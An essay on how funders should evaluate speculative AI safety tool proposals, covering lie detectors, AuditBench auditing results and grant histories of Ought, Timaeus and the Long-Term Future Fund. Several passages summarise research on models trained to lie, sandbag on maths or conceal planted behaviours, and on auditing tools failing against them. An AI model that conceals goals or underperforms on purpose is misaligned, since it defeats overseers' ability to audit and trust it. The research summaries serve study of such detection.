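# How funders should judge speculative proposals for AI safety engineering tools

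## What a safety-tool proposal claims and who judges it

AI safety tools are software and methods for detecting, measuring, preventing or ruling out unsafe behaviour in AI systems. Foundations and government agencies fund many of them, usually before anyone knows whether they work. An applicant presents a prototype, a first version that works under conditions its makers chose, and asks for money to develop it into a tool others can rely on. The funder has to judge how much the prototype proves.

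The tools differ widely. A backdoor detector checks a trained model for planted behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. For example, an image classifier might read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the stop sign has a yellow square stuck on it. An interpretability method tries to explain what a model is computing from the numbers inside it, for instance by finding a pattern of activity associated with text about government regulation. A verification toolkit helps engineers prove mathematically that a system obeys a written rule, such as that a battery controller never charges a cell past its limit.

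### Six claims in one proposal

"Fund this tool and AI will be safer" sounds like a single claim. It contains six, and different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The tool works in the makers' demonstration | Working code, and an outsider who reruns it and gets the same result |
| It works on unseen cases | A test on cases the makers never saw, scored against the simplest existing method |
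| It works on newer models and against people trying to defeat it | Tests on models released after the tool, and attacks by people with a reason to break it |
| Someone will use it | A named user who tried it in their own work and did better with it |
| Its use lowers risk | A decision that would come out differently with the tool, and the tool's error rates in that setting |
| Nobody would build it without the grant | Other funders' plans, the applicants' other offers, similar work already under way |

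A prototype usually supports only the claim in the top row, which leaves the other five uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that each claim has a 70 percent chance of being true if the ones above it are true. All six then hold with probability 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent. A perfect demonstration makes the top claim certain and raises the probability to 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent.

### Whether the tool works

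Lie detectors for language models are a useful case because researchers have published tests relevant to most of the table. In this research, a model lies when it makes a false statement that it believes is false, and a detector is meant to distinguish lies from honest replies.

Even a tool's demonstration is worth rerunning. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a detector that caught at least 96 percent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, reran that work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They found a discrepancy in the released code that set the alarm threshold, and after they corrected it the detector caught 73.2 percent of lies.

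The 1 percent rate of false positives, or alarms on harmless cases, matters too, because harmless cases are usually far more common than harmful ones. Suppose a company runs this detector over a million replies, of which 1,000 are lies. It gets 732 real alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about 7 percent of the alarms are genuine. At the original 96 percent detection rate, the share would have been only about 9 percent. The correction has a larger effect on the number of missed lies, which rises from the 40 the company would have expected to 268.

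A holdout test scores a tool on cases that its makers never saw while building it. For example, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained a detector on replies in which a model lied because someone had told it to, then tested the detector on other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a question from a user with a stated harmful purpose. New examples of the instructed lies would have made a weaker test, because a detector could pass by picking up on the instruction and still fail on every other kind of lie.

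Something like this happened when Cooney and colleagues changed how their models came to lie. They first tested four detectors on 31 openly available models of widely varying sizes, all prompted to lie, and every detector tended to do better on the more capable models. Then they trained 13 models to conceal something, such as deliberately poor performance on maths questions in English, and checked in each model's written reasoning that it held the belief it was denying. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.5. For the three detectors that rely on a model's internal activity or answer probabilities, the median fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. The fourth, a language model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose lies showed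 up there. Nobody had yet trained a model to beat the detectors, which the researchers regard as an important next step.

A score also needs a baseline, the simplest existing method for the same task. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours that the models do not admit to, and had an AI agent look for the behaviours with one auditing tool at a time. Their baseline, the same agent with only ordinary chat access, succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, in which a second model writes many varied text openings for the target to continue, raised that to 58.0 percent. "Honesty steering", which alters a model's internal activity to push it towards honest answers, lowered it to 22.3 percent. Without the baseline, a 22.3 percent success rate against models trained to keep secrets might look promising, even though the agent did better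 without the tool.

The same experiment gives some idea of how resistance affects a tool's performance. The group of models that was hardest to audit had learned its behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. On this group, nine of twelve tools scored below plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Use, risk and what would have happened anyway

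Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which performed well when tested alone often failed to help the AI agent using them. The agent never called a plain text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered one. In other runs it followed false leads from a noisy tool, or had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. A human auditor might do better. Still, a maker's demonstration shows the tool being used by the person who understands it best, and that person is rarely the eventual user.

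Whether using a tool lowers risk depends on what the user does with its output. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector will be one tool among several, where a moderate signal is enough to tell an auditor where to look next. The strong hope is that it will support statements such as "this model does not believe it has that goal" with at least 95 percent confidence, so that a developer could base a safety argument on them. They judge the strong hope to be far beyond current methods and the weak one still plausible. An applicant who does not say which hope a tool is meant to meet has not yet said what would count as success.

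The last row of the table concerns the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), a guide from a careers charity, gives an example from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field and the charity's own main funder. Coefficient gave seed money to two researchers leaving a major AI company. Both had other job offers, and the grantmaker Catherine Brewer thinks a slower decision would probably have meant no new organisation. That is the funder's own account, but a funder can at least check whether applicants have other offers. The guide also warns of the opposite case, adverse selection, in which a project may lack money because everyone who looked at it closely turned it down.

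### Who decides

Most of the money comes from foundations. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

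Government research agencies also pay for tools, and they can build tests into their programmes, as the American TrojAI programme did for backdoor detectors. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a platform for public grant proposals, lists AI Forge, a programme through which the US agencies DARPA and NSF offer university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on interpretability, control and robustness. In Britain, the AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million with money from companies and foundations.

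Regrantors are experts who receive a budget from a funder and make grants from it on their own judgement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the programmer Jaan Tallinn finances, has around 40 "speculators" with roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. Because only one expert has to be convinced, regranting is quick and gives unusual ideas a chance, but there is no colleague who might ask about the baseline. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, suspects that the "freewheeling" regranting of 2022 may be back, but offers this as an impression, without figures.

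Hazell (2026), writing in March after two and a half years at Coefficient, estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in adjacent jobs brings the total to perhaps 70 to 90. Hazell expected them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026.

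That now looks low. Manifund's figures for expected giving in 2026, as of 1 November, add up to about $1.85 billion across 13 funders. This total counts some money twice, because one funder's grant can be part of another's budget, and some of the figures are targets or guesses. Manifund's staff figures add up to about 140, but they include operations staff (it counts 75 people for Coefficient, whose AI grant teams have 43), so they can't replace Hazell's estimate. Even with 90 people, $1.85 billion is about $20 million per person.

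More money for AI safety may be coming. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the seven founders of the AI company Anthropic have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, worth $112 billion at the price of its November share offering. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much of the founders' or employees' money will go to safety. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that existing funders' fortunes also depend heavily on AI valuations. A funder who promises payments two years ahead is relying partly on share prices to be able to make them.

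### How they judge

Hazell divides grantmaking into passive and active. Passive grantmakers judge proposals that come in, and can also ask for a different budget or make the second half of a grant depend on milestones, which are results the project has promised to reach by a set date. Active grantmakers start new projects. They pick a gap, describe a project that would fill it and look for someone to run it. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, a call for founders that opened in September 2026, works partly this way and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

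The two styles leave funders prone to different misjudgments. A funder that sought out a founder because nobody was doing the work has good reason to think the grant makes a difference. But that funder is judging its own idea when it assesses whether anyone will use the tool, so it needs an outside opinion more than a passive grantmaker does.

Either way, the judgement is mostly informal. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers calculate less than their colleagues in some other fields and rely on rules of thumb, intuition, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants. They are also getting faster. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator, and the foundation approved an initial $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. That is enough time to call referees but hardly enough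 for an independent team to test a prototype, so that test has to come before the application or after the first payment.

Funders can check their gut feeling against the base rate, which is the share of similar past projects that succeeded. If 4 of 20 earlier detectors still worked on models released a year later (an invented figure), a funder would start by giving a new detector a 20 percent chance of doing the same, and its makers need to explain how it differs from the earlier ones.

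The winner's curse is the tendency of the highest-scored proposals to be overrated. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a fund hosted by Manifund, gave its first $1 million to 33 of 581 applications. If all 581 had been equally good and scores had differed only through reviewers' errors, the top 33 would still have stood out, and every one of them would have been overrated. The remedy is to mark high scores down, and by more when scoring is noisier. Real errors are not purely random, since applicants have reason to oversell. Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors share the cost of projects that paid evaluators recommend, says there are "very few reliable proxies" for a good grant, and fewer still that are hard to game.

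### Two ways to be wrong

A funder can err by funding a tool that does not work or by rejecting one that would have worked. The harm from the first error depends on how the tool fails. If the failure is obvious, the funder loses the grant and some staff time. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a smaller grantmaker, accepts such losses as part of "hits-based giving". It says in *Our grantmaking process* that it is open to work with a high risk of failure if success could be worth a great deal, and compares this approach to venture capital. Other failures do wider damage. A few grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regret grants they consider harmful, including some for poor research that discredited a promising approach.

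The venture capital comparison depends on limited losses, since an investor can lose only the stake. The harm from a safety tool that fails unnoticed has no such limit. If a company releases a model because a detector raised no alarm, and the detector was no better than chance, the harm is whatever the model goes on to do, however small the grant was. Sheshadri and colleagues warn of this false confidence when they advise against testing tools on models trained in only one way.

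When a funder refuses a good tool, the protection it would have given is lost until someone else builds it. Another funder may step in, or the applicants may come back with better results, so the loss is often partial. It is also invisible and easy to forget. Hazell regularly saw plausible proposals rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to evaluate them. MATS, now a large training programme for safety researchers, was a side project of some students when Coefficient first funded it in 2019. The grant was $250,000, and the first cohort had five fellows. A funder who insisted on proof would have rejected it. But if MATS had failed, the loss would have been close to $250,000, because nobody was relying on it to declare a model safe.

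The size of a grant is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence to demand. A funder can reasonably give $200,000 to a project that is unlikely to succeed, to find out whether its detector works on held-out data, because nobody is acting on the results yet. Funders should demand more evidence when someone proposes to treat the absence of a warning from the tool as a sign of safety, even if that step costs them almost nothing.

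## Bets on people: the Long-Term Future Fund, Ought and Timaeus

A funder considering a first grant often has no holdout test to look at, and sometimes no tool. Many grantmakers then judge the applicants more than the plan. Three grant records are public enough to show how this has gone: those of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants for work on risks to humanity's future; Ought, a non-profit that wanted to make machine reasoning easier to supervise; and Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks change during training.

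### The case for backing a team

Research plans usually change within the first year. Ought was new when Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave it $525,000 in May 2018, and nobody could know which of its experiments would be worth continuing. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* (2018) argued that the topic was important and neglected, but its other reasons were mostly about people. Paul Christiano, a researcher who advised the funder, liked the work, and Open Philanthropy wrote that "we trust his judgement". Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, seemed "ready to notice and respond to any problems by adjusting his plans". If applicants are going to rewrite their plan anyway, a funder who studies it closely will learn little about the work they end up doing, but a founder's willingness to drop a bad idea should last.

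Grantmakers also often know too little to judge the plan, but they may know someone who can judge the person. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, a staff member's look back at Manifund's grants, Richardson (2025) calls this the "sweet spot" for regranting, because an expert who has worked with an applicant knows things that donors cannot learn from public information.

The Long-Term Future Fund has published unusually frank reasoning about its bets on people. In the round described in *April 2019* (2019), it recommended grants worth $923,150. One fund member recommended three independent researchers in almost identical words, saying that their research directions were promising and that every conversation with them taught the member a lot about AI safety. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety organisation, would assess the quality of their work later.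 Another write-up concerned a doctoral student working on "impact measures", which are supposed to keep an AI system from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. The recommender thought this line of work very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems and endorsed only the student's approach to doing it. The deciding factor was other researchers' enthusiasm.

Regrantors still reason this way. In *Where regrantors give*, Manifund's public index of its regrants, Joel Becker justifies $150,000 for Lyptus Research, a young group in Sydney, by citing the competence of one of its people. He adds that colleagues heavily influenced this view.

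I would not dismiss any of this for a first small grant, but it is hard for anyone else to check. A second reviewer can't rerun a conversation the way they could rerun a demonstration. Closeness to an applicant also creates bias, even as it gives the recommender private information. The write-up disclosed that one of the three independent researchers had founded a software company with the fund member who recommended the grant. Apart from legal restrictions, the fund required only that grantees spend the money "in some fashion" on the project they had applied for.

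One recommender did plan to assess the work later. A researcher who had just left another organisation received money to find a new role, and the recommender warned that a further application in six months would require reading the research properly. This is a rough form of staged funding, in which a small first grant is a bet on the person and the funder judges the work before paying more.

### What became of the fund's grants

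In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Sempere reviewed the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. He excluded five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest, and sorted the other 23 by outcome.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
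| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30 to 40 percent, but the figures in his own table are slightly higher. Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, did at least as well as expected, and they account for about 41 percent of the money. The six grants with unknown outcomes matter more than this discrepancy, because the success rate is 48 percent if they all failed and 74 percent if they all succeeded.

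Sempere worked quickly and mostly alone, searching Google and two online forums for each grantee. He checked whether the grant had achieved its stated purpose or, if the plan had changed, something similarly valuable. Many grantees had hardly any presence on the internet. When he followed up on some of them, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find, so finding nothing online was only weak evidence that a grant had failed. He kept most of the individual verdicts private to spare the grantees, so outsiders can check only two.

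One of those two is a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant "more successful than expected", the top category. Sempere also noted that nobody knew whether the videos produced researchers or donors. So even a top rating is based on output and gives little evidence of whether a grant lowered any risk.

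The review gives some support to the case for backing people. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. Sempere gives no figures for this, and points out that a rule favouring such applicants has a drawback, since people would have to start their projects unpaid. Still, the observation favours judging people by what they have already done. For example, a funder can check whether an applicant has built software that strangers use, without relying on the impression the applicant makes in conversation.

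The 48 percent is nearly useless as a base rate for safety tools. The fund was paying for videos, workshops, a community centre in Moscow, self-study and theoretical research, and a rating of "as expected" depends on how much someone expected.

### Ought: the plan changed, as predicted

Ought studied whether a group can solve a hard problem when each member sees only a small piece of it, an approach it called factored cognition. This matters for safety because a person who can't check a powerful AI system's answer to a difficult question may still be able to check each small step that led to it. If so, human supervision could keep working as the systems improve.

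The Long-Term Future Fund gave Ought $10,000 in November 2018 because it found the approach "interesting and worth trying" and the team strong. It kept the grant small because Ought needed recruits more than money. In April 2019 it gave another $50,000, largely for the same reasons but also to make Ought less dependent on two donors. By then Ought had run about 100 participant-hours of experiments, but the fund did not mention any results from them.

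Open Philanthropy gave much more, adding $1 million in 2019 and $1,593,333 in 2020. It had planned to check in once a year and ask about hiring, research, testing, changes of plan and whether other researchers were building on the work. It would lean strongly towards renewal if its staff and advisers found the progress impressive. These are sensible questions, but no answer to them would have counted against factored cognition. Christiano was well placed to understand the idea but also likely to favour it, so his support wasn't independent evidence. He was funding Ought himself, eventually adding $900,000 to a later round, and Open Philanthropy cited one of his essays to explain the approach.

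To its credit, Ought ran a test and published a disappointing result. It wrote short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews, and showed each participant a single step without the review or the rest of the argument. Participants caught some invalid arguments by spotting an implausible step. But they disagreed so much about which steps were valid that Ought called the method brittle "in its current form", even for arguments of one to five steps. Ought expected that larger arguments, more varied evidence and different instructions would help.

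At the end of 2019, Ought finished its experiments on evaluating arguments. It then built Elicit, an AI assistant that first helped forecasters and later helped researchers review scientific literature. As of 2022, more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit and about 10,000 used it each month. In 2023, Ought spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its charter (Ought 2023). Ought sold the new company the intellectual property, transferred most of its staff there and kept an equity stake. Elicit raised $9 million in seed funding.

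Ought tested its original safety claim about people and found that participants who saw only single steps could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, but not reliably. Its larger claim was that supervising a machine's reasoning process, instead of only its results, is "better for alignment in the long run", and it described Elicit as an implementation of factored cognition because Elicit supervises this way. User numbers cannot show whether the larger claim is true. A test would compare two versions of the same model, one supervised step by step and the other only on its final answers, and count how often each misled its supervisors. As far as its public reports show, Ought never made that comparison.

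Open Philanthropy was right about the founder. He adjusted the plan when he met a problem, and built a product that thousands of people chose to use. But the safety question remained about as open as it had been in 2018, because a team free to change its plan can also drop the claim that attracted the safety funding.

A milestone could have kept attention on that claim without tying Ought to a failing method. Suppose Open Philanthropy and Ought had agreed in 2018 that, before the next large payment, participants should give the same verdict on a single step at least 80 percent of the time (an invented threshold). If Ought had missed that target, Open Philanthropy could still have funded Elicit, but it would have had to decide afresh whether a research assistant was a good use of safety money.

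### Timaeus: a small grant for a large question

Timaeus began with an aim that was closer to testable. In August 2023 the Manifund regrantors Evan Hubinger, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd gave a total of $143,200 to a planned six-month project on developmental interpretability. Researchers using this approach look for abrupt changes, called phase transitions, during a neural network's training, and try to use them to explain the structure that forms inside it. The approach draws on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics.

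The bet was again partly on people. Hubinger had mentored the project's leader, Jesse Hoogland, in the MATS training programme, and two respected safety researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, endorsed the agenda. But according to Richardson, the grant would succeed if it settled whether the agenda was viable, even if it produced no major research result. Timaeus planned to seek $1 million to $5 million in 2024 if the research went as hoped, so spending $143,200 to help decide whether to fund that larger request was a good use of a first grant.

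The arrangement did not state what result would count as a negative answer. Timaeus warned that transitions might exist but be invisible to simple measurements. This is a fair scientific point, and it is why Timaeus planned to begin with small systems in which it could definitely show them. But it also meant that the team could have explained away a failure to find transitions in larger systems.

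Richardson concluded in 2025 that the answer was yes, citing numerous papers, a conference and talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. But Richardson, who worked for Manifund, described the review as low-confidence and claimed only a shallow understanding of the research. The papers and invitations show that other researchers found the work interesting, but not whether it can detect or prevent unsafe behaviour better than a simpler method, which the 2023 grant was not going to settle.

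Larger funders followed. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $455,000 later in 2023, and Coefficient Giving made grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. Open Philanthropy's list of grants, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, shows the smaller 2025 grant as $1,557,000 for operating expenses.

The later grants may not be separate confirmations of the research, because the first one was public. Other funders could see who was backing the work and why, and Hoogland is "pretty sure" that this helped Timaeus win later money. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have found the money anyway, and credits Manifund with getting it started several months sooner. Manifund can't take full credit for attracting the later grants and also count them as independent verdicts on the research. If they would have come anyway, the early grant mainly let Timaeus start sooner.

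### Checking the $160 million success

Manifund (2026) now lists Timaeus first among its successes, on the grounds that it merged with Resolution and earned a $160 million grant, Coefficient Giving's largest ever for AI safety. Most of this is accurate. Researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute launched Resolution, a non-profit, in June 2026, and four of its seven named founders came from Timaeus. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive calling the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

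Resolution explains in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Those conditions concern growth and do not require any research result. Resolution acknowledges that all of its research bets could fail.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) estimates the return on the grant by treating Timaeus as a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20 percent of the $160 million, or $32 million, which is 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At that rate, Manifund's $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the regranting programme has cost to date.

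The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. With only the $108 million base, the return is 36-fold and the stake is worth just under $5.2 million, slightly less than the programme cost. The calculation also leaves out dilution. If a start-up sold 20 percent of itself in each of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds, a 2023 investor's share would shrink to about half its original size (0.8³). With both changes, the stake is worth about $2.6 million, half the cost of the programme.

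The 18-fold figure isn't a return in the usual sense, because the "price" of Timaeus comes from what one later funder decided to give. A start-up's investors can be wrong about its value for years, but eventually customers either pay for the product or don't. A high price for Timaeus shows that Coefficient Giving has great confidence in the people at Resolution, and perhaps that Manifund spotted them early, but it doesn't measure safety per dollar.

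### Why a few successes do not give a success rate

Manifund also argues more generally that, because giving is hits-based, "looking at a few successes can prove the value ...". It describes six successes, including Timaeus and early support for Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform; a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in language models; and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. Together these grants come to about $740,000.

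The full index has 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million. The six successes therefore cover about 3 percent of the projects and 15 percent of the money. Some of the other projects probably did well too, but a programme could have the same six success stories whether most of its other projects succeeded or all of them failed. A funder judging a new application needs to know which of these is the case. Manifund also chose the six in hindsight, with help from an AI system that ranked past grants by how well they had turned out.

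Defenders of hits-based giving can reply that the success rate is the wrong measure. If one grant in 200 is worth more than the whole budget, the other 199 can fail and the programme will still be worth more than it cost. The arithmetic is correct, and Sempere's table has a real weakness here because its category "more successful than expected" covers everything from a pleasant surprise to a triumph. The table would look the same if one of those 23 grants had produced nearly all of their value.

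But the reply depends entirely on the value of the largest success, and closer inspection shows that the figure for Timaeus is unreliable. It also holds only if a success of this size happens again. If one project in 201 turns out this well and a donor funds 80 new ones, the chance of at least one such success is 1 − (200/201)⁸⁰, or about 33 percent. And one success in 201 is weak evidence about the underlying rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 37.

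A funder who counts on a few large successes can also be content with any success rate. Sempere felt some disappointment at 30 to 40 percent, then suggested that it might show the right appetite for risk. A reader of the review wondered whether so many good outcomes meant that the fund was too cautious. Both views are defensible. Unless a funder says beforehand how large a success would have to be, and how many failures it would make up for, no outcome can show that the strategy is going badly.

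Funders can do better than this with prototypes of safety tools, because they can often define a hit before they pay. For example, a hit could be a detector that still beats its baseline on models released a year later. Manifund could also replace its list with a hit rate. It already publishes its regrants, often with the regrantor's reasons, so a reviewer could draw 40 projects at random and look up what became of each.

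### How Coefficient Giving shapes what it funds

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical proposals, started from topics, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund had often started from people. It described 21 research areas. The foundation marked eight as favourites, including tests of whether standard safety methods catch planted backdoors, and warned that three others faced a high bar, among them new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million.

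Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest. The foundation aimed to reply within two weeks and invited promising applicants to send research plans, a timeline, a budget and a description of their organisation. For small grants, a short video call usually completed the process. Larger grants required more discussion of the foundation's main doubts, and new organisations faced a higher bar and more checks. The foundation asked some applicants to "revise and resubmit" and gave them three more months.

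The foundation encouraged people who had barely thought about these topics to apply, so it did not require a track record in safety. Some of the area descriptions also contain the beginnings of an evidence standard. On interpretability, the foundation observed that researchers had found few cases in which looking inside a model worked better than methods that use only its inputs and outputs, and it asked for progress on useful, realistic tasks. Applicants could tell from this which comparison the foundation cared about. They had little room to report one in three hundred words, so that had to wait for the proposal stage.

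In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel (2025) reports spending most of the job getting better proposals, by describing wanted projects, pitching ideas to researchers and steering applicants towards more ambitious versions. Jason Gross, for example, asked for $10,000 for computing in one experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to attempt a larger project in the mathematical verification of software. They founded Theorem, a start-up that joined the accelerator Y Combinator and then raised money at one of the highest valuations in its cohort. Both founders say they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant.

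That is good evidence that the grant changed what happened, which few funders can show so clearly. Like the Timaeus story, though, it doesn't show that the grant improved safety, since the outcomes are an accelerator place and a valuation. The hundredfold increase also raises the question of what evidence supported it. The original $10,000 would have paid for an experiment. A funder excited about a larger plan can still pay for the experiment first and use the result to help decide on the next $990,000, unless the delay would lose the team.

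How well reshaping works depends on the person doing it. A colleague of Mendel's wrote that without Mendel's technical knowledge, the foundation would have made fewer and less valuable grants in interpretability and theory. A critic agreed that such knowledge is important but thought most of Coefficient's grantmakers lacked it about the hardest parts of alignment. The critic suggested that they find it difficult to learn because most people who talk to them are hoping for money.

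### Written criteria and explicit numbers

Some applicants want funders to rely less on this sort of judgement. The most detailed complaint, about governance grants, came in 2025 from the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that stopped work after several funders turned it down. Its author had previously spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which judges scored applications against a published rubric. For example, a rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. The AI safety funders sent the Center rejections with no scores or benchmarks, and the author concluded that they applied no formal criteria to most governance applications.

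Open Philanthropy had published considerations for governance grants, such as track record and cost-effectiveness, which it weighed "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average cleared a threshold. But neither funder had said what earns a point, which an applicant or colleague would need to know to dispute the result.

One manager at the fund replied that no functional fund anywhere has formalised criteria, but the homelessness programmes seem to be counterexamples. Another grantmaker made the better objection that people game whatever a funder counts. If advocacy groups earn points for meetings with congressional staff, they will hold many pointless meetings. The critic proposed scoring the quality of the meetings too, and letting grantmakers overrule the total as long as they write down why.

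I find the complaint about transparency persuasive, but it doesn't prove that the results were worse. A rejected applicant has an interest in the matter, and a vague letter doesn't show that the decision was wrong. The homelessness example doesn't show that scoring picks better projects either, which would take studies of reviewers' accuracy. It does show that rubrics are easy to write when everyone agrees on what is useful and can count it, as with apartments for homeless people. The makers of a speculative safety tool have few such facts when they first apply, so a rubric at that stage would mostly reward well-written applications. A year later, they may be able to report the tool's detection rate on unseen cases, its false alarm rate and its margin over the baseline. Funders could therefore rely on judgement for the first payment and write the criteria for the second into the grant agreement.

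Funders can also discipline their judgement by estimating a grant's value in numbers. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested comparing projects by how many "micro-dooms" they avert. A micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, so a project that lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100. The manager later gave up on the idea after deciding that correct estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly have to rely on qualitative best guesses.

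Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors and researches their priorities, still puts numbers on things whenever possible and gives them real weight in decisions. This helps most when comparing grants with different aims, such as technical research and better government policy, because intuition provides no common scale for them. Stein-Perlman thinks donors lose a great deal by comparing projects only within a field, because a typical project in a great field can be more than ten times as good as one in a mediocre field.

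A simple calculation also suggests that grantmakers should put more time into finding excellent projects than into judging borderline ones. Suppose a funder has $1 million to grant, and its weakest acceptable project is worth 1 per dollar. Finding a project worth 10 per dollar gains $9 million of value over that baseline. Correctly accepting a project worth 1.5, or rejecting one worth 0.5, gains only $500,000, so one excellent find is worth 18 correct decisions about borderline projects. This is the best argument for the way Mendel works, provided that the grantmaker can recognise a 10. Projects that look like a 10 are also the most exposed to the winner's curse, which Stein-Perlman warns new grantmakers about.

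Yet Stein-Perlman advises most people not to copy the method, because their estimates are "often terrible, much worse than mere intuition". One of Stein-Perlman's own calculations shows how easily an estimate could go wrong. It puts the value of a year of the AI safety non-profit sector at about 50 billion marginal dollars, and that of one good researcher at about 1/5,000 of this, or $10 million a year. A reader who sees only the $10 million can't tell how uncertain it is. If both inputs are ten times too high, the figure drops to $100,000, which may not cover the researcher's salary.

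Stein-Perlman suggests an easier method for everyone else, keeping a list of projects that seem about equally good and comparing each new one with those. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund does much the same with an old grant that was only just worth funding. If a new proposal costs three times as much, the manager asks whether three more grants like the old one would do more good. Funders can answer that without estimating the chance of catastrophe, but they have to find out how the old grant turned out.

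## How well reviewers and forecasters predict which projects succeed

Few AI safety funders have published what became of their grants, but there is more evidence from other fields. American energy and health agencies keep records of thousands of applications and their reviewers' scores, which economists have used to test whether the scores predicted project outcomes. More recently, AI researchers have tested how well experts predict the results of AI experiments. Hardly any of the projects in these studies were safety tools, so funders have to consider whether each finding applies to the proposals they review.

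### What a small first grant buys

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied the US Energy Department's grants to small companies, which are awarded in two stages. A company first applies for up to $150,000 for nine months of work to show that its technology can function. If it makes progress, it may then apply for up to $1 million for a bigger, two-year demonstration.

Companies that win grants may do better than companies that lose simply because they were better to begin with. To account for this, Howell used a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above a cutoff with those just below it. Officials ranked the companies in each competition, about ten on average, without knowing how many would win. A separate office then set the number of awards, which averaged 1.7, so the officials who ranked the companies did not choose the cutoff. Howell also checked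 that companies just above and just below the cutoff had similar ages, patents and past investment, so any later gap between them is probably due to the grant.

*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an earlier version of the article, estimated that the $150,000 grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent and its chance of earning any revenue from 52 to 63 percent. The chance of getting venture capital rose by about 17 percentage points for companies under three years old and by less than 5 for those ten years or older.

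The $1 million grant had no clear effect on later investment. Howell's estimates are small and imprecise, some positive and some negative. Even if the true effect were at the top of the margin of error, the $150,000 grant did five or six times as much per dollar. In a follow-up for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, Howell (2019) found that the larger grant roughly doubled a company's patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them, but had no significant effect on jobs, revenue or wages. Too few companies applied for the larger grant to allow a close comparison at the cutoff, so these later estimates compare all winners with all losers, which would normally make a grant look better than it is.

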